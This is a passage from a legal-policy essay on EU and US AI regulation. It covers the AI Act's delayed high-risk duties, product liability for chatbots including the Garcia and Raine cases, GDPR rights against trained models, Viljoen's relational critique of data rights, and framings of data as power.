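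The Commission had wanted the duties to apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were available. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The standards bodies therefore have no formal control over when the duties begin, although their lateness helped delay the insurance rules by sixteen months.

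Older systems may be exempt from the high-risk duties for longer. If the company lawfully sells one copy of its insurance tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. A lift may keep its design for decades, but developers update software often, so the length of the exemption will depend largely on which updates count as significant. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

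The amendment also relaxes some checks. If the law on a product allows self-assessment against standards, the manufacturer does not need an outside assessor merely because the product contains high-risk AI. AI in machinery moves almost entirely to the EU's machinery rules, which the Commission must update to give consistent protection. Providers that exempt themselves from the high-risk tier must still register, but with less information. The EU presents these changes as simplification that maintains the level of protection. It also added bans, which apply from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

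### Products or bureaucratic processes?

Kaminski and Selbst argue that the Act treats AI systems like lifts or children's toys, when many are closer to bureaucratic decision-making. The epilepsy tool does the work of a clerk who sorts applications. People who deal with a bureaucracy usually want to know the reasons for a decision, correct mistakes and appeal, whereas someone buying a lift mainly wants it to be safe.

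Treating AI systems as products affects which harms get closer scrutiny. Many systems that could physically injure someone face an outside check, while most that could affect someone's rights are assessed only by their provider. The test under EU law is normally whether someone has violated a right, but a product regime reduces risk to an acceptable level and recalls products that turn out to be dangerous, which assumes that some harm will occur. It also assumes that a technology should be fixed so that people can use it. A company could make its epilepsy tool accurate and equally reliable for every group of applicants, and an applicant might still object that no insurer should guess at illnesses from letters. The risk management duty covers fundamental rights, so a strict assessor could take that objection seriously, but the assessor is the company selling the tool.

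Oxford Law Blogs (2025) similarly objects that the strongest duties are those an auditor can check, such as documentation and registration, and that no authority decides publicly, before a system is deployed, whether it should be used at all.

The product framing also affects who enforces the law. Finland planned to give its transport and communications agency a central role, and Italy chose its cybersecurity agency, while some other countries preferred their data protection authorities. Kaminski and Selbst expect uneven results, since many of these bodies know product safety better than fundamental rights. The Act gives injured people no right to sue a provider and few individual rights beyond an explanation of some decisions. Kaminski and Selbst think fewer cases will therefore reach the Court of Justice, which has done much to strengthen data protection by ruling on disputes that individuals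 started.

The Act does allow some redress through consumer organisations. Since July 2026, they have been able to enforce it under the EU's directive on representative actions. They could seek an injunction or, where national law allows, compensation for many people at once. But someone has to find and fund such an organisation, and the high-risk duties it would rely on do not yet apply.

Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, trace the difficulty to structural differences between product safety and fundamental rights, the two legal traditions that the Act combines. They draw on three familiar themes in writing on law and technology, all of which the drafting history illustrates. Technology tends to change faster than law (the pacing problem), and lawmakers had to add general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The way lawmakers look at a technology affects which of its problems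 they notice (the regulatory lens), and the early drafts barely mentioned the people whom AI systems affect. Existing bodies and habits influence how new tasks are handled (institutional path dependence), and member states gave new duties to agencies they already had. An earlier version of the paper, also titled *The EU AI Act*, warned that the mixture might deliver too little of both product safety and rights protection.

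The Act's defenders reply that it was meant to work alongside the GDPR, discrimination law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Those laws give people legal claims, so the Act can concentrate on improving systems before they cause harm. Kaminski and Selbst accept that this partly justifies the design. Checks before sale also help people who would never complain. Representative data, for instance, benefits applicants who don't know that a model read their letters. The logs and documents the Act requires could also become evidence when someone sues under another law.

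We do not yet know how well product rules can protect rights. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that methods for managing risks to fundamental rights are immature compared with those for health and safety, and therefore calls for regulators to learn quickly as they apply the Act. Because of the postponement, they will have little experience with the high-risk rules before 2028.

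### Compensation after harm in the EU

Product liability normally backs up product safety rules, so someone injured by a product that passed its checks can still claim compensation. The EU has had a harmonised product liability law since 1985, although Kaminski and Selbst write that it has none. Directive 2024/2853 replaces that law for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write the new directive into national law by that date.

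The new directive treats software as a product, whether installed or used over the internet, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially. Liability is strict, so claimants do not have to show that anyone was careless. The maker of a defective component is liable as well as the maker of the whole product, so a frontier developer could be liable for a defective model in another company's product.

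A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning after sale, and cybersecurity. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if it results from an update, or the lack of a safety update, within the manufacturer's control. Manufacturers can generally defend themselves by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove that defence.

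The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard when the evidence is inside a company's model. Under the directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the company refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

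The AI Act's high-risk duties could therefore help claimants after all, since a breach may establish a defect. They will not help with claims over most companion chatbots, which are not on the high-risk list.

The directive is limited by what it counts as damage. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. Its preamble excludes discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss as grounds for a claim. An applicant overcharged by the epilepsy tool has therefore suffered no damage under the directive, and neither has the woman whose posts trained the model.

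The preamble also says that information is not a product. In a 2021 liability case, the Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. If a chatbot gives the same advice, a court will have to decide whether to treat it as information, like the column, or as a software malfunction.

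The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered more kinds of harm. It dealt with fault-based claims, including claims for discrimination. Courts could have presumed that a company's breach of certain duties caused an AI system's harmful output, and could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims for discrimination or financial loss therefore depend on other EU laws and on national rules that differ by country.

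### Is a chatbot a product in the United States?

American product liability is mostly state law, and many courts start by defining products as tangible goods sold commercially and things sufficiently like them. Claimants want an AI system to count as a product because they can then rely on strict liability for a defective design or a missing warning. Companies usually reply that they provide a service or that the claim is really about speech.

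Two older cases show how courts have decided what counts as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), mushroom collectors fell seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software might be one if it doesn't work as its designers intended. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a man released before trial allegedly killed a woman's son, and she sued over the risk-scoring tool that New Jersey judges used in deciding whom to release. Another appeals court held that the tool was not a product, partly because it supplied information and recommendations. The tool was part of a bureaucratic process in Kaminski and Selbst's sense.

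*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question in court for a chatbot built on a large language model. Megan Garcia sued in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app where users chat with fictional personalities. Garcia argued that the company had designed the app to seem human and keep children engaged, without adequate age checks or warnings.

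In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in its design rather than from the ideas or expressions in it. She was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. She also allowed a claim to proceed that Google was liable as a component maker because of technology it had allegedly contributed.

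The distinction between design and expression works for a missing age check but is harder to apply to what a chatbot writes, because the training that shaped the design also produces the words. A trial might have tested the distinction, but in January 2026 the parties, including Google, agreed to settle, as did families who had sued in other states. They did not disclose the terms. The ruling came from a trial court at an early stage of the case, so other judges need not follow it, and no jury decided whether the app was defective.

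The lawsuit may still have had an effect. In late 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Regulators and legislators were also pressing the company, so it is hard to tell how much Garcia's claim contributed.

Other families have used the same theory. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over the design of ChatGPT, and OpenAI denied responsibility. The following month, senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan bill that would settle whether AI systems are products by defining them as products. It would also create a federal right to sue.

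### How far liability can reach

Liability has practical advantages over the AI Act's approach. Courts can apply a general idea such as "defect" to a companion chatbot that no legislature had in mind. Liability also needs no new agency, no list of high-risk uses and no finished standard. It compensates the injured person, and lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal documents.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation. Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about the risks and how to reduce them, which is plausible for frontier AI, and when going to court only after accidents is cheaper than supervising everyone. It works worse when companies cannot pay for all the harm they cause or when victims are unlikely to sue.

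Liability can give a developer too little reason to prevent harm that it could not fully pay for. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets could spend $50 million on a safeguard that removes a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The safeguard prevents $1 billion in expected harm, so it is well worth buying. But the developer can lose no more than its $20 billion, so the safeguard reduces its expected losses by only $20 million. If liability is its only motive, the developer will not buy the safeguard.

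Compulsory insurance can narrow this gap only if insurers are willing to sell it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Another option, proposed by the law professor Gabriel Weil, is to let courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that point to a larger, uninsurable danger, so that developers pay for the risk of catastrophe while they still can. But courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and some disasters might occur without a smaller case first.

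Liability also works poorly when harm is spread thinly across many people. If the epilepsy tool overcharges 200,000 people by €60 each, the losses total €12 million, but almost nobody would go to court over €60, even if the law recognised the loss. Group actions help when someone can identify the group and show what caused the loss. They are less useful for harms such as a gradual loss of trust in what people read online, where no one can say which system harmed whom.

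Money also cannot undo some injuries, as in the Garcia case. For such harm, deterring companies through liability matters more than the payment, and recall looks like the better remedy. Recall works well when the developer runs the model on its own computers and can change or withdraw it at once. If the developer has published the weights, people may already have copies that no authority can collect.

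## What follows from treating people as holders of rights?

Product law deals with unsafe or defective products. Under the rights framing, people can make demands of a company without having bought anything from it or been injured. The GDPR, the leading example of this framing, has applied since 2018 and also covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU. EU lawmakers wrote it before modern language models existed, so regulators and courts are still working out how people can exercise their rights when a model has already learned from their data.

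### The lawful ground for training

Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person. The woman's posts about her epilepsy are personal data if someone could work out who she is, even though she published them herself. A company that decides why and how to use personal data is its controller and needs a lawful ground for using it. Developers who copy web pages usually rely on the ground of "legitimate interest", because they cannot ask millions of strangers for consent.

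A developer that relies on legitimate interest as its legal ground must prove that it meets three conditions. It must pursue an interest that is lawful, real and precisely stated. It must need the data for that purpose, meaning no less intrusive method would do. The rights of the people concerned must not override its interest. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, accepted in its Opinion 28/2024 that legitimate interest can support the development of AI models. But *A Tempting Shortcut* (European Law Blog, 2026) explains that the board insisted on a case-by-case assessment and did not make this ground a default.

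Using data about health, religion, sexual orientation or other sensitive matters needs a further justification, such as explicit consent or the fact that the person has manifestly made the information public. The woman may have made her own information public by posting on an open forum, but if she also described her sister's seizures, her sister has not made that information public.

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne faced this question in May 2025, when a consumer organisation asked it to stop Meta from training its models on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of adults in the EU. The judges refused after a summary examination. They accepted Meta's legitimate interest, partly because it used only public posts and had let users object beforehand. They thought the ban on using sensitive facts about third parties took effect only once the person concerned asked for removal. On that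 reading, the ban protects the sister only if she finds the post, realises that Meta may train on it, and asks for its removal.

### Using the rights against a trained model

The right of access entitles a person to know whether a company holds data about them and to receive a copy. A developer can search its training files for a name or username, but if it cannot tell which pages concern the person, the GDPR excuses it from most requests until the person supplies more information. Someone who wants to protect their privacy may therefore have to tell the developer more about themselves.

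Correction is harder, because a model has no file on anyone that an employee could amend. In March 2025 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, complained to his country's data protection authority that ChatGPT had said he had been convicted of murdering two of his children. The story was false, but it included the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. Later versions of ChatGPT could search the web and stopped repeating the story, but nobody outside the company could check whether the false association remained in the model's weights.

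A person can demand erasure when, for example, the company used the data unlawfully or no longer needs it. Deleting the woman's posts from the training files is easy, but training on them has already changed the model's weights. The developer could retrain the model without her posts, but for a frontier model that would be far out of proportion to one request. It could filter the outputs, which hides the information without removing it. Or it could try machine unlearning, which adjusts the weights to make the model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Researchers have recovered supposedly unlearned information, for instance by training the model a little further, so a developer would struggle to prove that unlearning had worked.

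Whether she can demand any of this depends on whether the model itself contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that it does not, because a language model stores statistical relations between fragments of words. In its view, people's rights apply to the training files, the inputs and the outputs, but not to the weights. Later that year the EDPB took a stricter view, treating a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting anyone's training data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. Otherwise the GDPR applies. If the developer trained the model unlawfully, a regulator can order it to delete the data or even the model.

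In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. But that order came from a public agency and applied to a small company. One person's erasure request is unlikely to force a developer to delete a frontier model.

The right to object works better, as long as the person uses it in time. It applies when a company relies on legitimate interest, and a company that receives an objection must stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. An objection made before training can keep the data out of the model, and one made afterwards can keep it out of the next model. People therefore need to know about the right early. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, penalised Character.AI in July 2026 partly because, according to Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children*, the company had not adequately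 told users about the right to object. Its privacy notice was also so vague that an Italian user could believe the company was already refining its models on their conversations, when it had not started to do so.

The Garante opened its investigation on its own initiative, without needing an injured claimant. In Florida, Megan Garcia could sue the same company only after her son had died.

### The right to an explanation

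The GDPR restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that significantly affect someone. They are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can insist on human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Decisions authorised by law need safeguards of their own. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice closed an obvious loophole by holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A software company that supplies risk scores to an insurer could also be covered.

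In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the Court explained what such a company must disclose. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit insufficient. An Austrian court had issued a final ruling that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to provide meaningful information about the logic involved, but the court responsible for enforcing that ruling did not know exactly what to require of the company.

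According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that assesses a customer's credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could make sense of it. It may be appropriate to tell the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

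A scoring formula with a few dozen inputs can meet this standard. The standard is much harder to meet with a large language model that reads applicants' letters, because nobody can fully trace how its weights produced an answer, and an explanation the model writes may not match what determined its output. The insurer could still follow the Court's suggestion of varying the data, for example by running a letter again without the sentence about having given up driving and checking whether the price changes. The applicant would then learn whether that fact affected the price, but not why.

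Workers have already used these rights to find out how software manages them. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose personal data and meaningful information about certain automated systems. In a related case, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human involvement, because it did not prove that its reviewers had the information and authority to change the outcome.

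### The proposal to amend the GDPR

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, would alter several of these rules. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Parliament had not adopted its position when The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reported the governments' vote, so none of the changes is law.

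| Subject | GDPR now | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data used for AI | Developer proves a legitimate interest case by case | Developing and operating AI "may be pursued for legitimate interests" | Keeps the clause, refers to the right to object |
| Sensitive data used for AI | Needs an exception such as explicit consent | New exception for developing and operating AI | Keeps the exception, adds safeguards |
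| Definition of personal data | Any information on an identifiable person | Changes the definition | Keeps the definition, adds a rule on pseudonymised data |
| Access requests | Company may refuse excessive requests | Company could refuse requests made for purposes other than data protection | Company could refuse if it proves "an abusive intention" |
| Automated decisions | A workable human alternative can show that automation was unnecessary | A human alternative would not be enough to show this | An early draft dropped the change |

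The last two rows matter most to people like the Uber drivers. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, writing for the European Trade Union Institute, applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases. They concluded that companies could have resisted the drivers' access requests by arguing that the drivers were gathering evidence for a dispute, and that Uber could have defended its automated fraud detection more easily. The Council's version of the change to access requests looks narrower. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) gives the example of someone who sends many near-identical requests solely to harm the company. On automated decisions, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the Commission's changes from a spring Council draft.

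The clause on AI has drawn the most criticism. *AI* (2026), by noyb, the campaign group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls it a "digital expropriation" that would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. It also notes that the Council's reference to the right to object adds nothing, because the right already applies.

The first charge goes too far, because the text leaves the three conditions of legitimate interest in place. *A Tempting Shortcut* argues more carefully that lawmakers would settle the first condition in advance for every developer, which could influence the rest of the assessment. If a developer never has to say precisely what it wants the data for, a regulator has little to weigh against the woman's privacy. The clause also treats training and operating a model alike, although operation exposes a different group, the people who type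 into the system and anyone they mention.

The rule on pseudonymised data could take some developers outside the GDPR. In draft guidelines published in July 2026, the EDPB says that the same records can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. According to Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026), an independent recipient with no realistic way of identifying anyone owes the people in the records no rights and could train a model on the data. A hospital could in principle pass coded patient files to such a recipient, but a supplier that processes them on the hospital's instructions would not be exempt.

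### Rights in the AI Act and the Framework Convention

Besides the duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, the AI Act has two provisions that deal directly with fundamental rights. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before first using such a system. The duty covers public bodies and private providers of public services for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, and every deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The insurer with the epilepsy tool must therefore describe how and how often it will use the tool, which groups the tool could affect, how it might harm them, how staff will oversee it, and what the insurer will do if something goes wrong. The insurer must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results but does not need its approval.

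Gauci, in *The European Union's AI Settlement*, contrasts the AI Act's assessment with the GDPR's data protection impact assessment. Under the GDPR, a company that finds a high risk it cannot reduce must consult the data protection authority before going ahead, so an outside body can stop the project. The AI Act's assessment mostly records how the deployer dealt with foreseeable harm. The insurer will probably have to complete both, because it is also processing health data, but only the GDPR's could prevent the tool from being used.

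Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions, Article 86 also applies when a human made the final choice, as in the common arrangement where a clerk approves what the software recommends. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and it does not entitle people to have the decision changed. Its practical effect also depends on the postponed high-risk rules.

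Outside the EU, the nearest equivalent is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU, but other countries may join the treaty. The United States, Canada and Japan have signed it, as have the EU and the United Kingdom. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

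The convention binds states, not companies. Each state must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. People significantly affected by a system must be able to get enough information to contest a decision and must have a way to complain to a competent authority. States must also assess risks and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For the rest of the private sector, including frontier developers, a state must address the risks but may choose its own measures. The treaty does not cover defence, and states need not apply it when protecting national security. A conference of the parties follows up on the treaty, but individuals cannot bring complaints under it to an international court. An applicant overcharged by the insurer would therefore still need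 to rely on national law.

The European Parliament wants to go further by expanding the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights to include rights to algorithmic transparency and to the protection of one's identity and likeness. It adopted a resolution proposing this by 405 votes to 133, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The resolution has no legal force, and changing the Charter would require every member state to agree.

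### Adam's tattoo and Ben's arrest

All these rights belong to the person whom the data or decision concerns. Viljoen argues that this leaves out the relationship that makes data valuable. She distinguishes the vertical relation between a person and the company that collects their data from the horizontal relation between that person and others who share a relevant trait. The horizontal relation exists because a company can use data about one of them to draw conclusions about the rest.

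Her example is Adam, a former gang member who regrets his past. He voluntarily uploads photographs of his tattoos to a social network for tattoo enthusiasts and labels them as gang-related, hoping to help identify other members. A company, TattooView AI, buys the network, trains a recognition system on the photographs and supplies it to the police. Officers then detain Ben, who has the same tattoo but shared nothing and has never heard of the company.

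Viljoen also gives a version in which the police photograph Adam's tattoos while he is in custody. There, Adam's rights happen to protect Ben, because Adam would refuse if he could. But in the voluntary version, Adam consented and approves of the result, so neither he nor the company has any reason to stop.

Property rights would not help Ben. If Adam owned the pictures, the company would have to pay him, but Ben would still be detained. Payment might even make matters worse by encouraging more people to sell. A lawful market also gives buyers some legal cover. Viljoen notes that US immigration authorities bought phone location data from a broker, when they might have needed a warrant to demand it from the phone companies.

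Consent and dignity-based rights also fail Ben. Adam could refuse collection, withdraw his consent or stop the police from using the pictures against him, but Ben cannot exercise these rights because they are claims over Adam's data. Even if Adam changed his mind, the company could learn the same pattern from someone else with that tattoo. Viljoen therefore locates Ben's interest at the level of two groups, the people whose tattoo pictures the company collects and the people on whom it uses the results. Each member of the second group has a weak interest in any single photograph but a strong interest in the whole collection.

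Economists would call the harm to Ben an externality, as in the model of data markets by Acemoglu and colleagues. Viljoen accepts the description but thinks it misses a difference from pollution. A factory owner would gladly get rid of pollution if that cost nothing, but a data company would not give up the ability to draw conclusions about people like Ben, because that is what it sells.

She also objects that the harm falls unequally. A homeowner, Alice, installs a video doorbell that shares footage with the police. Two neighbours, one white and one Black, appear in the footage equally often without having agreed to it, but the Black neighbour runs a greater risk of violence if someone reports her. A law based only on Alice's consent treats the two neighbours the same.

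Individual rights can also block uses of data that benefit everyone. Viljoen imagines a public water authority in a drought that needs household data to share out water fairly. If people can opt out on grounds of autonomy, the authority plans badly, and the poorest and driest districts suffer most. The same right would apply equally to a private company that wanted the data to sell bottled drinks. Viljoen thinks the law should be able to distinguish between the two uses, and she proposes that the public decide such questions collectively.

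### What European law gives Ben

Viljoen writes mainly about American law, but the GDPR gives more protection to someone in Ben's position. A company's conclusion about an identifiable person is that person's personal data. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that information indirectly revealing a sensitive fact, in that case sexual orientation, is itself sensitive data. The insurance applicants whose letters suggest epilepsy therefore have claims of their own. The insurer needs a special justification for processing health data, and applicants can ask what it inferred and contest a fully automated decision. The GDPR also provides compensation for non-material damage, which the new Product Liability Directive does not do for a breach of privacy.

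This narrows Viljoen's objection but does not remove it. The applicants' rights begin only when the insurer applies the system to them. They have no say over whether a developer collects other patients' posts or trains a model that can recognise epilepsy from ordinary prose. General-purpose models make this more pressing because nobody has to build a special tool. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) showed that language models could already guess from Reddit users' comments traits such as where they lived and how much they earned. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time.

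Consent can also fail to protect the applicants. Suppose the insurer offers a discount to anyone who lets its software read their letters. Healthy applicants accept because they have nothing to lose, and the insurer then treats a refusal as a sign of illness. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, so a regulator might reject the scheme even though each applicant's choice to accept would look reasonable.

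### Are the rights a cover for risk management?

Viljoen assumes that European law is built on rights and finds those rights insufficient. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, question that assumption, arguing that instruments such as the GDPR and the AI Act use the language of rights but really serve to manage risk, balance interests and preserve stability in a union of many states. They argue mainly against Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, whose book *Digital Empires* (2023) contrasts a rights-driven European model with a market-driven American one and a state-driven Chinese one.

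Mei and Sag compare EU and US rules in data privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, employment and misinformation. Their clearest example is cybersecurity, where they contrast preventive risk management in Europe with an American approach driven by agencies. The EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires important organisations to manage risks and report serious incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours. It gives people whose data is stolen almost nothing to claim. However, few people would describe cybersecurity law as a charter of rights, so the example does little to weaken Bradford's argument.

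Privacy is a harder test of the rights framing. Mei and Sag argue that European and American privacy law have different origins and aims, and that European privacy rights are tools of regulation. Much of the GDPR fits their description. It promotes the free movement of data, reserves its heaviest duties for risky processing, and lets a company's interests outweigh a person's objection.

The Court of Justice's decisions fit Bradford's account better. In 2014 the Court annulled an EU directive that made phone and internet companies keep records for the police. In 2015 and 2020, in cases that began with a complaint by Schrems, it struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. These rulings unsettled policing and trade across the EU, which is hard to explain if stability was the overriding aim. C-203/22 also supports Bradford's account, because the Court refused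 to let trade secrets automatically defeat a customer's claim over a €10 phone contract.

Both accounts are therefore right about some of the law. Mei and Sag describe the AI Act well, with its standards, self-assessment and lack of redress for individuals, while Bradford describes data protection as the Court has developed it. Neither explains the Digital Omnibus well, since the Commission defends it as a way to make European companies more competitive. Lawmakers' motives also matter less to a claimant than Mei and Sag's argument might suggest. The Austrian customer could enforce the right to an explanation whether its drafters cared about dignity or about orderly markets. Mei and Sag's practical conclusion is more modest and harder to dispute. They argue that Europe's approach needs evidence in its favour before other countries copy it, without claiming that the American approach is better.

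### Replies to the charge of individualism

People don't have to exercise their rights alone. The GDPR lets a person authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue for them, and member states may let such organisations act without being asked. The consumer group in the Cologne case represented no particular user. A collective claim could bring together everyone whose letters the insurer had scanned, including people who would never sue over €60 on their own. Collective claims work less well against training, because the company must have infringed each member's own rights, and it hasn't infringed Ben's when Adam uploads his photographs.

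Other intermediaries can pool rights as well as lawsuits. One driver's file shows very little about how Uber sets pay, but a union that collects files from hundreds of drivers can look for patterns. Information obtained under an individual right then helps the whole workforce, including drivers who never requested anything. The proposed limits on access requests would therefore affect more than the few people who make them. Viljoen cautions that data trusts, which manage pooled rights for their members, usually answer only to the people who supplied the data, so a trust made up of people like Adam might vote to help the police.

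Individual cases can also change the law for everyone. Schrems's complaint about Facebook affected thousands of companies that sent data to the United States. But this route is slow and depends on unusually persistent people. The Court of Justice received C-203/22 in 2022 and decided it in 2025, and by then the customer had already won once.

The most persuasive reply is that rights were meant to work alongside the GDPR's general duties on companies, and that authorities can investigate without a complaint, as the Garante did with Character.AI. Viljoen would also keep some individual rights, for example over unique biometric identifiers and against being singled out from data collected to study a whole population. She disagrees with the GDPR's defenders mainly about whether its general duties take enough account of people like Ben. They could, since an impact assessment must consider risks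 to people in general, not only to those who supplied the data. But the company writes the assessment, does not have to publish it, and usually has to consult the authority only if it concludes that a high risk remains.

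## What follows from treating data and AI as sources of power?

Writers who use the power framing care more about how the insurer in the epilepsy example came to control the terms on which strangers buy insurance than about whether it assesses its own software honestly. But they do not all mean the same thing by power.

Most who treat data and AI as sources of power mean that companies gain power over people and markets. An insurer can use AI to charge applicants more for an illness they never mentioned, and the company that built the software can choose which insurers can use it. Others worry about governments, since a police force with similar software could search a city's messages for people who hold a particular opinion. A few mean that AI systems themselves make decisions. If an insurer's clerks approve every recommendation because they have no time to check, the model in effect sets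 the prices. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues even count AI as a fourth societal actor beside people, governments and companies.

Each claim needs its own evidence and law. Competition law can restrain the software company but not the police. Constitutional limits on searches apply to the police but usually not to the insurer. Neither kind of law helps much when the people nominally in charge have stopped checking.

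### Selling predictions and keeping the data

Pistor (2020), in *Rule by Data*, argues that control over data is a form of power rather than ownership. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because trading has costs, such as finding a partner and agreeing a price, and managers can sometimes organise the work more cheaply inside a firm. On this account, firms should have shrunk when information technology cut those costs enormously, but the technology instead produced some of the largest companies in the world. Pistor thinks power explains this better than costs do.

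Her argument follows the data from collection to use. Companies collect data by recording what people do, without any real exchange, and the "agree" button only imitates a bargain. They then process the data and sell clients access to predictions. Unlike a farmer who sells wheat, the company keeps its data and can sell predictions from it again. Raw data is non-rival, but the company makes the predictions scarce by choosing who gets them. The clients use the predictions on their own customers, many of whom supplied the data. Although the sale still looks like a voluntary contract, these customers lose the value of their data and some of their ability to choose freely, because the seller can predict their behaviour and they know little about the seller.

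Pistor was writing about advertising and online shopping, and her account fits frontier AI only in part. Developers usually keep the model and sell access to it. But they publish their prices, customers can compare several models, and a student who pays for a chatbot is not buying predictions about anyone else. The account fits much better when a business uses the model on other people, as the insurer does.

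### Deciding what becomes data

Before anyone can collect data, someone has to decide what to record. Fisher and Streinz (2021), in *Confronting Data Inequality*, call this the "power to datafy". They reject the comparison of data to oil because data does not exist until people choose what to measure, which categories to use and what device to measure with.

Governments can choose what data not to record. Forty-two countries reported on their progress towards the UN's development goals, but none of their reports contained data on refugees. In the United States, campaigners criticised the immigration enforcement agency for not tracking people who caught COVID-19 in detention and might die after their release or deportation. Companies now make many more of these choices, because they run the phones, browsers and sensors that record daily life.

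Fisher and Streinz therefore doubt that sharing existing data is enough. If a company donates its records to a country that has few of its own, the country also inherits the company's choices about what was worth recording. They think most law fails to address this because privacy and intellectual property rules treat data as an object that already exists and do little to regulate who controls the systems that create it. They do not want governments to take over those systems wholesale, since a government can also ignore or exploit marginalised groups.

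The woman's forum posts became training data because the forum's owner kept them as public text. A patient who discussed her seizures only at a hospital support group contributed nothing to that data, so a model probably learns more about patients who write online than about those who don't. The GDPR gives the support-group patient no right to ask for a model that contains more information about people like her.

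### Who sets the objective?

Kasy (2025), in *The means of prediction and the production function of AI*, defines AI as systems that maximise a measurable objective. Kasy, an economist, thinks most controversies arise because people disagree about the objective itself, although critics often complain that a system failed to achieve it. For example, software that screens out job applicants who might join a union can work perfectly, and its victims object to what it is meant to do. Kasy argues that whoever controls the inputs (data, computing power, expertise and energy) chooses the objective.

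To explain why so few companies control them, Kasy uses a formula that researchers at Google DeepMind fitted to language models in 2022:

prediction error = A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28 + L₀

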